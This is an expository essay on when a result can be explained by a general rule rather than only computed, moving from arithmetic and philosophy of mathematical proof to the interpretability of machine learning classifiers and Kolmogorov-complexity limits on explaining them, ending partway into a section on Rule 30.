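# When a Machine Learning Prediction Can Be Explained by a General Rule and When It Can Only Be Computed

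## Explaining a result and describing how it was computed

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for each case. Such programs label photographs, screen loan applications and write text. Their builders often cannot say why a given input led to a given output, and computer scientists call the study of this problem interpretability. Much of it is technical, but one part is older than computers and belongs to the philosophy of explanation. A person can have a complete and correct record of how a result was produced and still not know why it came out that way. Elementary arithmetic has clear cases of this.

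### Two multiplications

The square of 111,111,111 is 12,345,678,987,654,321. The digits climb from 1 to 9 and then go back down to 1. Long multiplication shows why. To multiply by a number made only of ones is to write the same row of ones over and over, each time one place further to the left, and then add. Four ones are enough to see it:

```
      1111
     1111
    1111
   1111
   -------
   1234321
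```

The rightmost column contains a single one, the next contains two, and so on up to the middle column, which contains four. After that, the rows drop out one at a time. With n ones there are n rows, and the column totals rise from 1 to n and fall back to 1. As long as n is at most 9, each total is a single digit, and the answer is the totals written in order.

That last condition also determines where the pattern ends. With ten ones, the middle column adds up to 10, which leaves a 0 and carries a 1. The carried 1 raises the next column from 9 to 10, which also leaves a 0 and carries a 1. The column after that goes from 8 to 9, and the carrying stops. The square of 1,111,111,111 is therefore 1,234,567,900,987,654,321, with two zeros in the middle and no 8 before them. The same reasoning applies in other number systems. The pattern holds up to seven ones in base eight, where carrying starts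 at eight, and up to fifteen in base sixteen.

The same procedure gives 48,271 × 93,157 = 4,496,781,547. The answer is the sum of five rows (337,897; 2,413,550; 4,827,100; 144,813,000; and 4,344,390,000). A few facts about this product have shorter explanations. It is odd because both factors are odd, it ends in 7 because 1 × 7 = 7, and it is near 4.5 billion because 50,000 × 90,000 is 4.5 billion. But there is little to explain why the fourth digit is a 6 beyond the column sums and carries.

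The column argument explains the result by deriving it from a general rule, meaning a statement much shorter than the list of cases it covers. It therefore shows what would have changed the result. The five rows only describe how the result was computed. They record the steps correctly, but no general rule shortens the record. Long multiplication is also a short rule, and it covers every product, but finding the fourth digit with it requires carrying out the multiplication. The column argument gives the square of nine ones without any adding.

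### Sixteen numbers on a keypad

Philosophers who work on explanation in mathematics have a favourite example of the same contrast. On an ordinary calculator the digits 1 to 9 sit in a square, with 7, 8, 9 in the top row and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Pick any row, column or main diagonal, type its three digits, then type them again in reverse. The bottom row gives 123321, or 321123 from the other end. There are eight lines and two directions, hence sixteen such numbers:

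```
123321  321123  456654  654456
789987  987789  147741  741147
258852  852258  369963  963369
159951  951159  357753  753357
```

All sixteen numbers are divisible by 37. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, took the example from *The Mathematical Gazette*. One contributor asked in the title of a note whether this was a coincidence, and Eric Nummela replied in a later note that it was not.

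Anyone with the calculator can prove the fact by checking. 123,321 is 37 × 3,333, and 951,159 is 37 × 25,707, and the other fourteen come out just as evenly. This is a perfectly good proof. It leaves no room for doubt, and it leaves the fact exactly as odd as it was before. D’Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, compares proofs of this kind to answering the question why metals conduct electricity by saying that gold does, and so does silver, and so does copper. (Some famous theorems have only case-by-case proofs, a few of them too long for anyone to read.)

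Nummela's proof starts from what the lines on the keypad have in common. Neighbouring keys differ by 1 along a row, by 3 along a column, and by 4 or 2 along the diagonals. So the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, and one can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting terms gives 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 1221(91a + 10d). And 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37.

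This confirms the result and also shows that 37 is not special, since all the numbers are multiples of 3 and 11 as well. It also covers numbers that don't come from a line on the keypad. For example, 1, 3, 5 are not in a line, but they go up in equal steps, and 135,531 is 37 × 3,663. It also shows where the pattern stops. If the third digit is off by one, as in 124,421, the number changes by 1,100, which is not a multiple of 37. A larger error in the third digit also breaks the pattern, because 37 is prime and a digit can never be off by as much as 37. A number built in this way is therefore divisible by 37 exactly when its first three digits go in equal steps.

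### What makes a proof explain

This distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces the debate over whether mathematics has any of the second kind from antiquity through the Renaissance. Since the 1970s, philosophers have proposed several accounts of what the difference is.

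In Lange's account, whether a proof explains a result depends on what people find striking about the result, such as its symmetry, its simplicity, or the fact that one property turns up in every case. A proof explains the result if it uses a feature of the same kind in the set-up of the problem. The striking thing about the calculator numbers is that all sixteen behave alike. By this criterion, Nummela's proof explains the result because it uses a property that the positions of the keys give to all sixteen numbers. Checking each number separately does not explain it, because the check doesn't use a shared property.

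Lange's main example of symmetry is a puzzle about a coin. A machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, and someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and flips it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, as is the chance of any other count from 0 to 2,000. One can prove this with a page of integration in which nearly everything cancels at the end. Another proof uses the same machine to make the flips. It picks 2,000 more random numbers, and each one below p counts as heads, so the number of heads is the number of later picks that fall below the first. Every count is equally likely because the first pick is equally likely to hold any rank among the 2,001, so the symmetry in the result comes from a symmetry in the set-up.

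On this view, some results have nothing to explain. Lange's example is a routine integral, that of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3, which equals 4. One proof may be shorter or neater than another, but none explains why the answer is 4 beyond showing that it is. The product 4,496,781,547 is another example. Other results are striking and still have no explanation. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 twice in a row, and mathematicians treat this as an accident because the usual formulas for e have nothing to do with base ten. Morley's theorem is also striking. It states that the lines cutting a triangle's angles into thirds always meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. It has several proofs, but Lange knew of none that traced the symmetry of the small triangle to anything in the large one.

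One obvious objection is that different people notice different features of a result. Lange accepts this, and grants that extraterrestrials who noticed other features ought to count other proofs as explanatory. But he rejects the conclusion that the philosophers Michael Resnik and David Kushner drew in 1987, that an explanatory proof is whatever kind of proof an audience wants. Someone may want to see all sixteen divisions done, but seeing them done won't tell that person why they all work. Lange seems right, because even if the audience determines which feature gets noticed, it doesn't determine whether an argument uses that feature.

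Mark Steiner's 1978 paper began the modern discussion, and its account of explanation does not depend on the audience. Steiner holds that a proof explains when it rests on a characterising property, one that sets an object apart from others in its family, and when changing the object changes the theorem in a way one can follow. His example is the proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Each prime occurs an even number of times in the prime factorisation of a square, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b², and the two cannot be equal. The argument still works with 3 in place of 2 but fails with 4, as it should, since √4 is 2, which is the fraction 2/1. The example of the repeated ones also fits Steiner's account very well, with the base as the thing to vary.

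Other cases fit this account badly. Lange points out that the best explanation of some facts about symmetrical figures fails when the figure isn't symmetrical, and can't be adapted to prove a related theorem. He also finds proofs that adapt easily but don't explain. For example, we can prove by induction that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, by checking 1 × 2 × 3 and then showing that if one such product is divisible by 6, so is the next. A similar proof shows that the product of any four is divisible by 24. But induction treats the first case differently from the rest, whereas the real reason is the same in every case, because any three consecutive numbers include at least one even number and one multiple of three.

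Philip Kitcher held that explanatory power comes from the whole body of knowledge. On his view, the best way to organise what people know derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and a derivation explains if it belongs to that best collection. This accounts well for why one formula is a better explanation than sixteen divisions. But brute-force methods also derive very many conclusions from very few patterns. Coordinate geometry can prove a huge number of theorems, and long multiplication can compute every product, so there is a strong case for including both in Kitcher's collection, yet neither gives much insight into the individual result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu also tested Kitcher's criterion on three methods of proof in algebra and found that it conflicted with the judgement of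 working mathematicians.

Other accounts identify explanation with the ability to say what would have happened had things been different. Lange and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both object that in mathematics this ability does not go along with explanatory power, and long multiplication supports their objection. It can be used to answer any question of the form "what if the first factor had been 48,272?", because one can always run it again. For an explanation, the answer has to follow from the general rule, as the failure at ten ones does, without a new computation each time. This matters for machine learning, where it is often easy to run the model again on a changed input.

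Some philosophers doubt that there is a class of explanatory proofs. Zelcer, in *Against Mathematical Explanation* (2013), argues that "explanation", as philosophers have used the word, does not apply to mathematics the way it applies to science. Wagner (2025) argues that it is hard to say when two pieces of writing contain the same proof, so explanatory value may not belong to single proofs.

The best evidence that judgements of explanatory value reflect more than personal taste comes from *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 38 mathematicians proofs of one proposition, two at a time, and asked which proof better accounted for why the proposition holds, whether or not it would help any particular reader. The mathematicians agreed to an extremely high degree, and their ranking conflicted in places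 with philosophers' claims about certain types of proof. The study covered only one proposition, and an earlier count by some of the same researchers found that mathematicians describe their work as explaining things only about half as often as physicists do. Still, it is hard to see how personal taste alone would produce such strong agreement.

The experiment's questions were comparative, and perhaps those are the better questions to ask. Wilhelm's *Comparing Mathematical Explanations* takes "at least as explanatory as" as the basic notion and analyses it in terms of the simplicity and structural depth of proofs. On this view, we can say that Nummela's proof is more explanatory than sixteen divisions without drawing a sharp line between proofs that explain and proofs that do not.

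### What a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. Most image recognition uses neural networks as classifiers. A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers that record the colour of each dot. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. In a common design, it then replaces any negative sum with zero. The results, called activations, become the input to the next layer, which has its own weights, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers. The last layer gives one score for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score.

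The weights come from training. Räz (2024) describes the usual method, supervised learning, in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. The developers collect many inputs together with the right answers and set some aside as a test set. The weights typically start as random numbers. A training program then runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch.

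A network with one weight can show a single training step. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16 if we define it as the square of the error. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point as −16, so increasing the weight slightly would reduce the loss. A downhill step of 0.05 times the slope raises the weight by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Real training repeats this many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once, without anyone writing down a rule for recognising cats. The finished network generalises if it also does well on the test set, whose examples were not used in training.

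A person who has the weights can correctly list every multiplication and sum that led from one photograph to the label "cat", but the list will be very long. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman mentions a report that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, has more than a trillion weights. Räz considers the most complete answer possible, which would include the whole model along with its training data and training history, and argues that it is not an explanation, because nobody could take it in.

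Even a short computation can fail to explain its result. Five rows of long multiplication are easy to follow, but they do not show why the fourth digit is a 6. An explanation, as Lange stresses, has to be selective. It picks out one feature of the set-up as responsible and treats the rest as irrelevant, which a full list of multiplications does not do. But Räz allows that for a simple enough model, a description of the function it computes is a full answer. If a lender's program adds two points for each year in a job, subtracts five for each missed payment and approves everyone above twenty, that description is already a general rule.

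Although a network runs on a physical chip, Buijsman argues that people want to understand the function from its inputs to its outputs, which is a mathematical object. The same network gives the same outputs on any machine that works properly. He therefore disagrees with some philosophers who treat the passage of signals from layer to layer as a causal process and want a causal explanation of it. He suggests that Kitcher's idea about proofs might carry over directly, so that an explanation of a model would gather many pairs of input and output under one pattern of argument.

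The problem is that mathematical dependence runs both ways. We can sometimes work out from a trained network what data it learned from, but no one would say that the network explains the data. Buijsman addresses this by looking at the order of the steps. Whenever the program runs, the data come before the weights and the input comes before the output, and explanations follow that order.

### Three questions about one prediction

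Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow as "cow". A person who asks why may mean any of three things.

One question is why the model gave this output. It may have responded to the shape of the animal, or to the grass, in which case it would have given the same label to an empty field. Most methods for explaining single predictions address this question.

Another question is why the output is correct. The label "cow" is correct because there is a cow in the picture, and zoology can explain further what makes an animal a cow. This explanation does not involve the model. If the network relied on the grass, the reason the label is correct is unrelated to the reason the network produced it.

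The remaining question is why training produced this model rather than another. Maybe nearly all the cows in the training set stood on grass. Buijsman gives a real case from facial recognition, where some systems worked well on light-skinned faces and far worse on dark-skinned ones because their training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. More representative data made the gap much smaller. This explains how training led to the gap, but not which features of a particular face the network responds to. The most general version of the question is why large networks generalise at all, when they often have so many weights that one would expect them to memorise their examples. In 2024, Räz listed several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer.

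For a pocket calculator, the three questions have nearly the same answer. It shows 4,496,781,547 because its circuits multiply, the result is correct because the user wanted to multiply, and the circuits multiply because engineers who knew the rule built it in. No engineer put the rule into a trained network, so researchers have to find out whether the network contains it.

Lange's condition also applies to a network that labels photographs. One label on one photograph may be no more striking than the digits of an arbitrary product, but it is striking that the network gets thousands of unfamiliar photographs right. As with the sixteen calculator numbers, many cases have the same outcome, which leads us to suspect that they have something in common.

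### How an explanation can be missing

When nobody can explain what a network does, the reason may lie in the task, the network or the people studying it. There are four possibilities, and more than one can be true at once.

1. No short rule exists. The right answers may follow so little pattern that any statement covering all of them is about as long as the table of answers itself.
2. A short rule exists, but somebody has to run it to the end. The middle digits of 48,271 × 93,157 are a mild case: the procedure fits on a postcard, and there is no evident way to read the digits off it without doing the work.
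3. A short rule exists and the network does not use it. A network might add two numbers correctly by some route that has nothing to do with carrying. The schoolbook rule then explains why its answers are right and does not explain why it gave them.
4. The network relies on features for which people have no concept. Nummela's proof is short because its readers already have the idea of digits that go up in equal steps, and a reader without that idea would be left with the list of sixteen numbers. A network may respond to some property of photographs that is just as regular and that no human word picks out.

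## How short a correct explanation can be

A simple counting argument proves that most possible classifiers can't be described by a short rule. The proof requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on how cleverly somebody words the rule. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each worked on such a measure in the 1960s, and it is now called Kolmogorov complexity. It gives strong results about all possible classifiers taken together, but much weaker ones about the classifiers people train. Some recent theorems about the limits of explanation are also weaker than they look.

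### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, counted in bits (single 0s and 1s). A million copies of "01" make a string of two million digits, but a one-line loop can print it, so its complexity is very low. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can compute as many of them as anyone wants. For a record of two million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound, by which fewer than one random string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. A classifier's complexity is defined the same way, except that the program must return the classifier's output for every input.

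The measure still depends on the programming language, but changing languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Someone who has a short program in Python and wants one in C can write a Python interpreter in C and put it in front of the Python program. The interpreter adds the same number of bits however long the Python program is.

That number hardly matters for an object of many billions of bits, but it can matter a great deal for a small one. A programmer could design a language in which one particular network has a one-letter name. Similarly, the length of a proof such as Nummela's depends on which ideas its readers already have.

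No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that works sets an upper limit on it, but failing to find a short rule doesn't prove that none exists.

### Counting classifiers

Suppose a lender asks twenty yes-or-no questions and then approves or refuses the loan. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. A classifier assigns approval or refusal to each set, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers.

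There are 2^10,001 − 1 programs of at most 10,000 bits, or roughly half a page of text: one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on. Each program computes at most one classifier, so fewer than one classifier in 2^1,038,575 has a program that short. For practically all classifiers, the only complete account is more or less the table of answers.

Allowing an explanation to be wrong 1% of the time barely changes this result. Such a program can be wrong on up to 10,485 forms, and about 2^84,700 classifiers lie within that distance of any given one. Together, the short programs therefore come within 1% of at most about 2^94,700 of the 2^1,048,576 classifiers. Coming within 1% of even half of all classifiers would take programs of about 964,000 bits, which is 92% of the length of the full table.

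*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states a stronger result of this kind. It claims that for a random yes/no function of n binary inputs, every explanation shorter than about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because a program of that length could store all but the last few hundred entries of the function's table, guess the rest, and be correct on almost every input. The calculation in the proof does support the claim for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. For the lender that is about 189,000 bits, so the corrected theorem still rules out any explanation a person could hold in mind.

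### Learned classifiers are not random

In nearly all of these classifiers, the answer for one form is unrelated to the answer for any other. No training method could learn such a classifier from examples, because the examples would carry no information about the remaining forms. A network trained on them would get about half of the test set right, the same as guessing. So when a network does well on a test set, we already know its answers follow some pattern.

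When there are many inputs, any classifier that runs on a computer is extremely far from random. A completely random classifier for the lender's twenty questions would fit on any computer, since its table of answers takes up only about 131 kilobytes. But with 300 yes/no inputs, the table would have 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and any program that fits on a disk is tiny by comparison. So although the counting argument shows that short rules are rare among all possible classifiers, it doesn't show that any actual network lacks one, or how short the rule for a given network can be.

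Some networks have very short descriptions. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) turns short programs into networks in which each loop becomes a repeated group of layers. We can write the layers A, B, C, C, B, C, C as A(B(C)²)², and the more repetitions there are, the shorter this is compared with the full list. But these networks were built from programs, and a network whose weights come from training may not have this repetition.

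*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go, a board game with vastly more positions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, there is no known compact way to judge how good a position is, and people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is because the rules for playing Go well have a long tail, so the rules left out of any short list still carry a lot of information.

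They think image recognition is more like Go. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At eight bits each, that is 800,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the size of a table of answers for all possible photographs. Nobody could read it as a rule, though. The figure is only an upper limit, since a better compression method might have produced a smaller network.

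### A rule and a list of exceptions

It is more useful to ask how much of the result a short rule covers than to ask, as we have so far, whether it covers every case. We can answer this by splitting the description into a rule followed by a list of the cases where the rule is wrong.

Suppose the lender's classifier follows a rule that takes 500 bits to write down, except on 1,000 randomly scattered forms, which get the opposite answer. Specifying which 1,000 of the 1,048,576 forms are exceptions takes about 11,470 bits, so the whole description is about 12,000 bits long, compared with more than a million for the table. The rule is a small part of that description, but it matches the classifier on 99.9% of the forms. The lender can use the rule to explain its decision to any applicant whose form follows it, but for the other 1,000 forms it can only point to an entry in the list of exceptions.

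The principle of minimum description length is to choose the rule that minimizes the combined length of the rule and its list of exceptions. It also gives a test for whether an extra rule has captured a real pattern, which is whether the rule shortens the list by more than its own length. A second rule of 300 bits that accounts for 600 of the exceptions passes, because it shortens the list by about 6,360 bits, but a 300-bit rule that accounts for only ten fails, because it shortens the list by only about 100 bits.

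Kolmogorov generalized this in a 1974 talk in Tallinn, which *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* cites as the origin of the idea. For each limit on the rule's length, his structure function gives the number of bits still needed to specify the data using the best rule within that limit. For a random table, the curve falls by one bit for every bit added to the rule, so no rule is better than a list. For the lender's classifier, it drops from more than a million to about 11,470 once the limit allows the 500-bit rule, then also falls by one bit for every bit added. The steep drop ends when the rule has captured the pattern, and the remaining bits describe accidental details. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, choosing the rule that leaves the fewest bits always gives the best fit at that length, even when the process that produced the data isn't among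 the candidate rules.

These definitions put no limit on computing time, so they count the output of a good random-number generator as almost pure pattern, although nobody could predict it without the generator's secret starting number. Finzi and colleagues address this with a two-part description for an observer with limited computing power, and call the length of the rule part "epiplexity". Photographs of animals have high epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels makes them unpredictable and leaves almost nothing to learn. A rough way to measure epiplexity is to train a network on the data, plot the loss as it falls, and take the area between the curve and its final level.

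### Rao's theorems

Rao applies Kolmogorov complexity to the explanation of AI systems, defining an explanation as any simpler function that approximates the model. The explanation error of a model at length k is the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve. The explanation complexity at error δ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose error is at most δ. Both definitions describe the same trade-off between length and error. The error can be either the average over inputs that occur in practice or the worst error on any input.

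The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If an explanation is shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, its output must differ from the model's on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would be a program for the model shorter than the model's shortest program, which is impossible.

This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. The same goes for several of Rao's other results:

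- A perfect explanation needs exactly as many bits as the model's complexity.
- Allowing longer explanations never increases the smallest possible error.
- Explaining the model near one input is, on average, no harder than explaining it everywhere.

These results are correct but give little information about any particular model. The gap theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which may not matter. The lender's 500-bit rule, for example, is more than 11,000 bits shorter than the full classifier and is still right 99.9% of the time.

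This weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The proof uses the worst error on any input. By that standard, an explanation wrong about one applicant in a million is as bad as one wrong about everybody. For some very complex models, a regulator who cares about the average error could have all three.

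Rao's results on smooth functions are more informative. A function is Lipschitz if its output can't change faster than some fixed rate L as the inputs change. Suppose a Lipschitz model takes d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and returns a score. We can cut the range of each input into m equal parts, which divides the space of inputs into m^d cells, and record the model's score at the centre of each cell. The resulting table is an approximate explanation of the model. To keep the error below δ, m has to be proportional to L/δ, so the length of the table grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, which is exponential in the number of inputs.

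That is an upper limit, since it gives the length of one particular explanation. Rao adds a lower limit, meant to show that no explanation can avoid the exponential growth, but the formula doesn't show this. Solving it for the length of the explanation gives about d × log(L/δ) bits, which grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The lower limit also can't hold for every smooth function, because a model that always returns 0.5 is as smooth as a function can be and can be explained exactly in one sentence.

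For the hardest smooth functions, though, the length of a correct explanation does grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a counting argument proves it. We can construct functions whose output changes no faster than their inputs by dividing each input's range into five equal parts, which splits the input space into cells. In the middle of each cell, we choose whether the output rises or dips by 0.1, and it returns to its base level at the edges. An explanation with an error below 0.1 has to get the direction right in every cell, so most of these functions need about one bit per cell. There are 25 cells with two inputs, nearly ten million with ten, and about 8 × 10^69 with a hundred.

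Explanations may be shorter for real data. Photographs of faces, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Rao shows that if the inputs that occur lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper limit is the dimension of that surface. If a model has a thousand inputs and its data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is about 10 instead of 1,000. This is probably the most encouraging theorem in the paper, although even an exponent of 10 can give a table far too long to read.

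Rao also argues that local explanations, which cover only the inputs near one case, are far shorter than global ones. The length Rao gives grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. This is correct for a very small neighbourhood, where the output hardly changes and a single number approximates it. For a larger one, Rao divides the neighbourhood into small regions and assumes that a short program can return the right value in each without storing the values. In general no short program can do this, because an explanation for a neighbourhood that contains many of the bumps described above needs a bit for each bump.

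Even where the theorem holds, the result is a strange kind of explanation. "Applications very similar to this one also score about 0.7" is short and accurate, but it doesn't give a reason for the score or show what would have changed it.

### Performance, faithfulness and length

Rao's framework compares a model with its explanation but leaves out how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions can't all hold together: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour.

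Satisfying only three of the four conditions is easy. In slides for a talk on the result, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". It has a short and perfectly faithful explanation, but it is useless. A system that only has to repeat the user's words does its job perfectly and is just as easy to explain, but the task is trivial. Anyone can explain an open chatbot with complete faithfulness by handing over its code and weights, but nobody could read that explanation.

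"Interpretable" has no agreed definition, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with "short" in their mathematics, reasoning that a text has to be fairly short before anyone can interpret it. A person reading at normal speed day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. A language model with 7 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, but would take seven years to read at four bits per weight. Memory is a tighter limit, since the record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

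The other three conditions are also defined exactly. Log perplexity measures performance, and it is low when the system gives the right output a high probability. If that probability is 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output the system might produce, to any desired precision. The complexity of the environment is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the input, averaged over the cases that occur.

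The theorem is then

expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the output given the input,

up to a logarithmic term and a constant that doesn't depend on the system. In a complex environment the right-hand side is large, so either the system predicts badly or its faithful explanations are long.

The proof again uses a two-part description. From a faithful explanation, a program can calculate the probability of each possible output and lay the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. Any binary fraction inside a stretch identifies its output, and a wider stretch needs fewer digits. The number of digits needed is about the log perplexity. A fixed decoding program can produce the right output from the explanation and those digits, so all three together can't be shorter than the shortest program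 that produces that output.

The inequality is correct, but it constrains fewer systems than the paper's title suggests. The correct output of the lender's classifier is always "approve" or "refuse", and a tiny program can print either word. The complexity of the output therefore can't exceed a small constant, whatever the input and however intricate the classifier, so the right-hand side is practically zero and the inequality holds automatically. An image classifier with a thousand categories adds about ten bits to that limit. The inequality can constrain only systems with long outputs, such as text or pictures.

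Even for those systems, the limit is mild. A program can always print a text by storing it, so the complexity of an answer is never much greater than its length. If a chatbot always gives the same 300-word answer to a certain question, then "the output is the following text", followed by the answer, is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that question, and it is only slightly longer than 300 words. The inequality never forces the average explanation to be much longer than the average answer, and people read chatbots' answers all the time. Suzuki and Wang correctly note that a global explanation must be at least as long as any local one, up to a constant, but this only raises the limit to the complexity of the most complex single answer.

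The same proof also applies to a long series of questions if we treat the questions as one input and the answers as one output. A global explanation then has to account for all the answers together. If the system gives the right answers with certainty, the explanation must be about as long as the shortest program that produces all the answers from the questions. For the lender's million forms, this is the counting argument again, and how much pattern the answers have is still an open question.

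Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Suppose the task is to predict a thousand coin flips. The output has a complexity of about a thousand bits, and the best possible system gives every sequence the same probability, so its log perplexity is also a thousand bits. "Each flip is fifty-fifty" is a short, faithful and complete explanation of this system. The inequality still holds, even though the environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The inequality requires long explanations only when much of the complexity comes from something a system could learn to predict.

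Whether human language is like that is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that it is, arguing that nobody got computers to write well until large language models arrived. They also grant that there is little hope of calculating the complexity in practice. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible, but it rests more on their hypothesis than on the theorem.

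### Short descriptions that do not explain

All these results use length as a stand-in for intelligibility, and some philosophers think the two are closely connected. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is a kind of compression, so that someone who understands a subject better can produce more information about it from less memorised material.

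One objection is that a program that makes zip files compresses text without understanding any of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) grants that compression doesn't require understanding. A stenographer could copy out the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue in shorthand and understand nothing about the planets. But the paper adds that a zip program picks up a little structure, because it works by finding repetitions and common symbols, and researchers have even used one as a crude text generator.

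Extreme compression makes a text harder to read. If the shortest program had any noticeable regularity left, one could use it to shorten the program further, so the shortest program looks like noise. The impossibility theorems still hold, because they require only that a long explanation is never intelligible.

That claim is open to doubt. Suzuki and Wang defend it by pointing out that a long but regular text, such as a million copies of "01", has a short equivalent. But most of an encyclopaedia doesn't follow from any short rule, and each article is still clear. Nobody can hold the whole book in mind, but a reader with one question needs only one article. Similarly, a full explanation of a large model is too long to grasp at once, but a person can still get a clear answer about one prediction if the explanation comes in parts that can be read separately.

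The second objection is more damaging to Kolmogorov complexity as a measure. Every trained network can be described by its training code, its data and the random seed that fixed its starting weights, because running the code again under the same conditions produces the same network. Nobody would think of this description as an explanation of the network's outputs. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the code for an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines, and that students learn to understand it, while nobody understands the millions of weights that training produces.

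For most networks this description is long because it includes the training data. The photographs in ImageNet take up far more storage than the weights of a network trained on them. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, and that much of it is arbitrary. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact.

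But some networks, such as AlphaZero, need no data. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing only against itself. Finzi and colleagues use it as an example because the rules of the game and the training method are both simple to describe, while the resulting network is large. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low. The training recipe is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, since a program with unlimited time could use it to rebuild the network and calculate the probability of every move. The inequality still holds only because the network's moves count as simple outputs, although generations of players failed to reduce good play to a book of rules. Suzuki and Wang list the lack of a limit on computing time as one weakness of their result.

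The recipe explains why training produced this kind of model, and an engineer can use it to build a similar system for another game. Lillicrap and Kording think it is the best understanding of such networks anyone has, and they suggest that neuroscientists should study how brains learn for the same reason. But the recipe doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers one move to another in a given position. To derive that preference from the recipe, someone would have to run the entire training process, and the recipe doesn't show which stone would have to be elsewhere for the network to choose differently.

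## Results that can be established only by a long computation

AlphaZero's training recipe is short, but finding out which move the trained network ranks highest requires running the whole recipe. Some much simpler rules also seem to need running step by step. The best-known one can be stated in two sentences, and in about forty years nobody has found a way to work out a later step without computing the earlier ones.

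### Rule 30

A cellular automaton repeatedly updates a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, by applying the same rule to every cell. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, such rules, numbered 0 to 255.

Under Rule 30, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell takes the value of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1, the first seven rows are:

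```
            1
          1 1 1
        1 1 0 0 1
      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1
```

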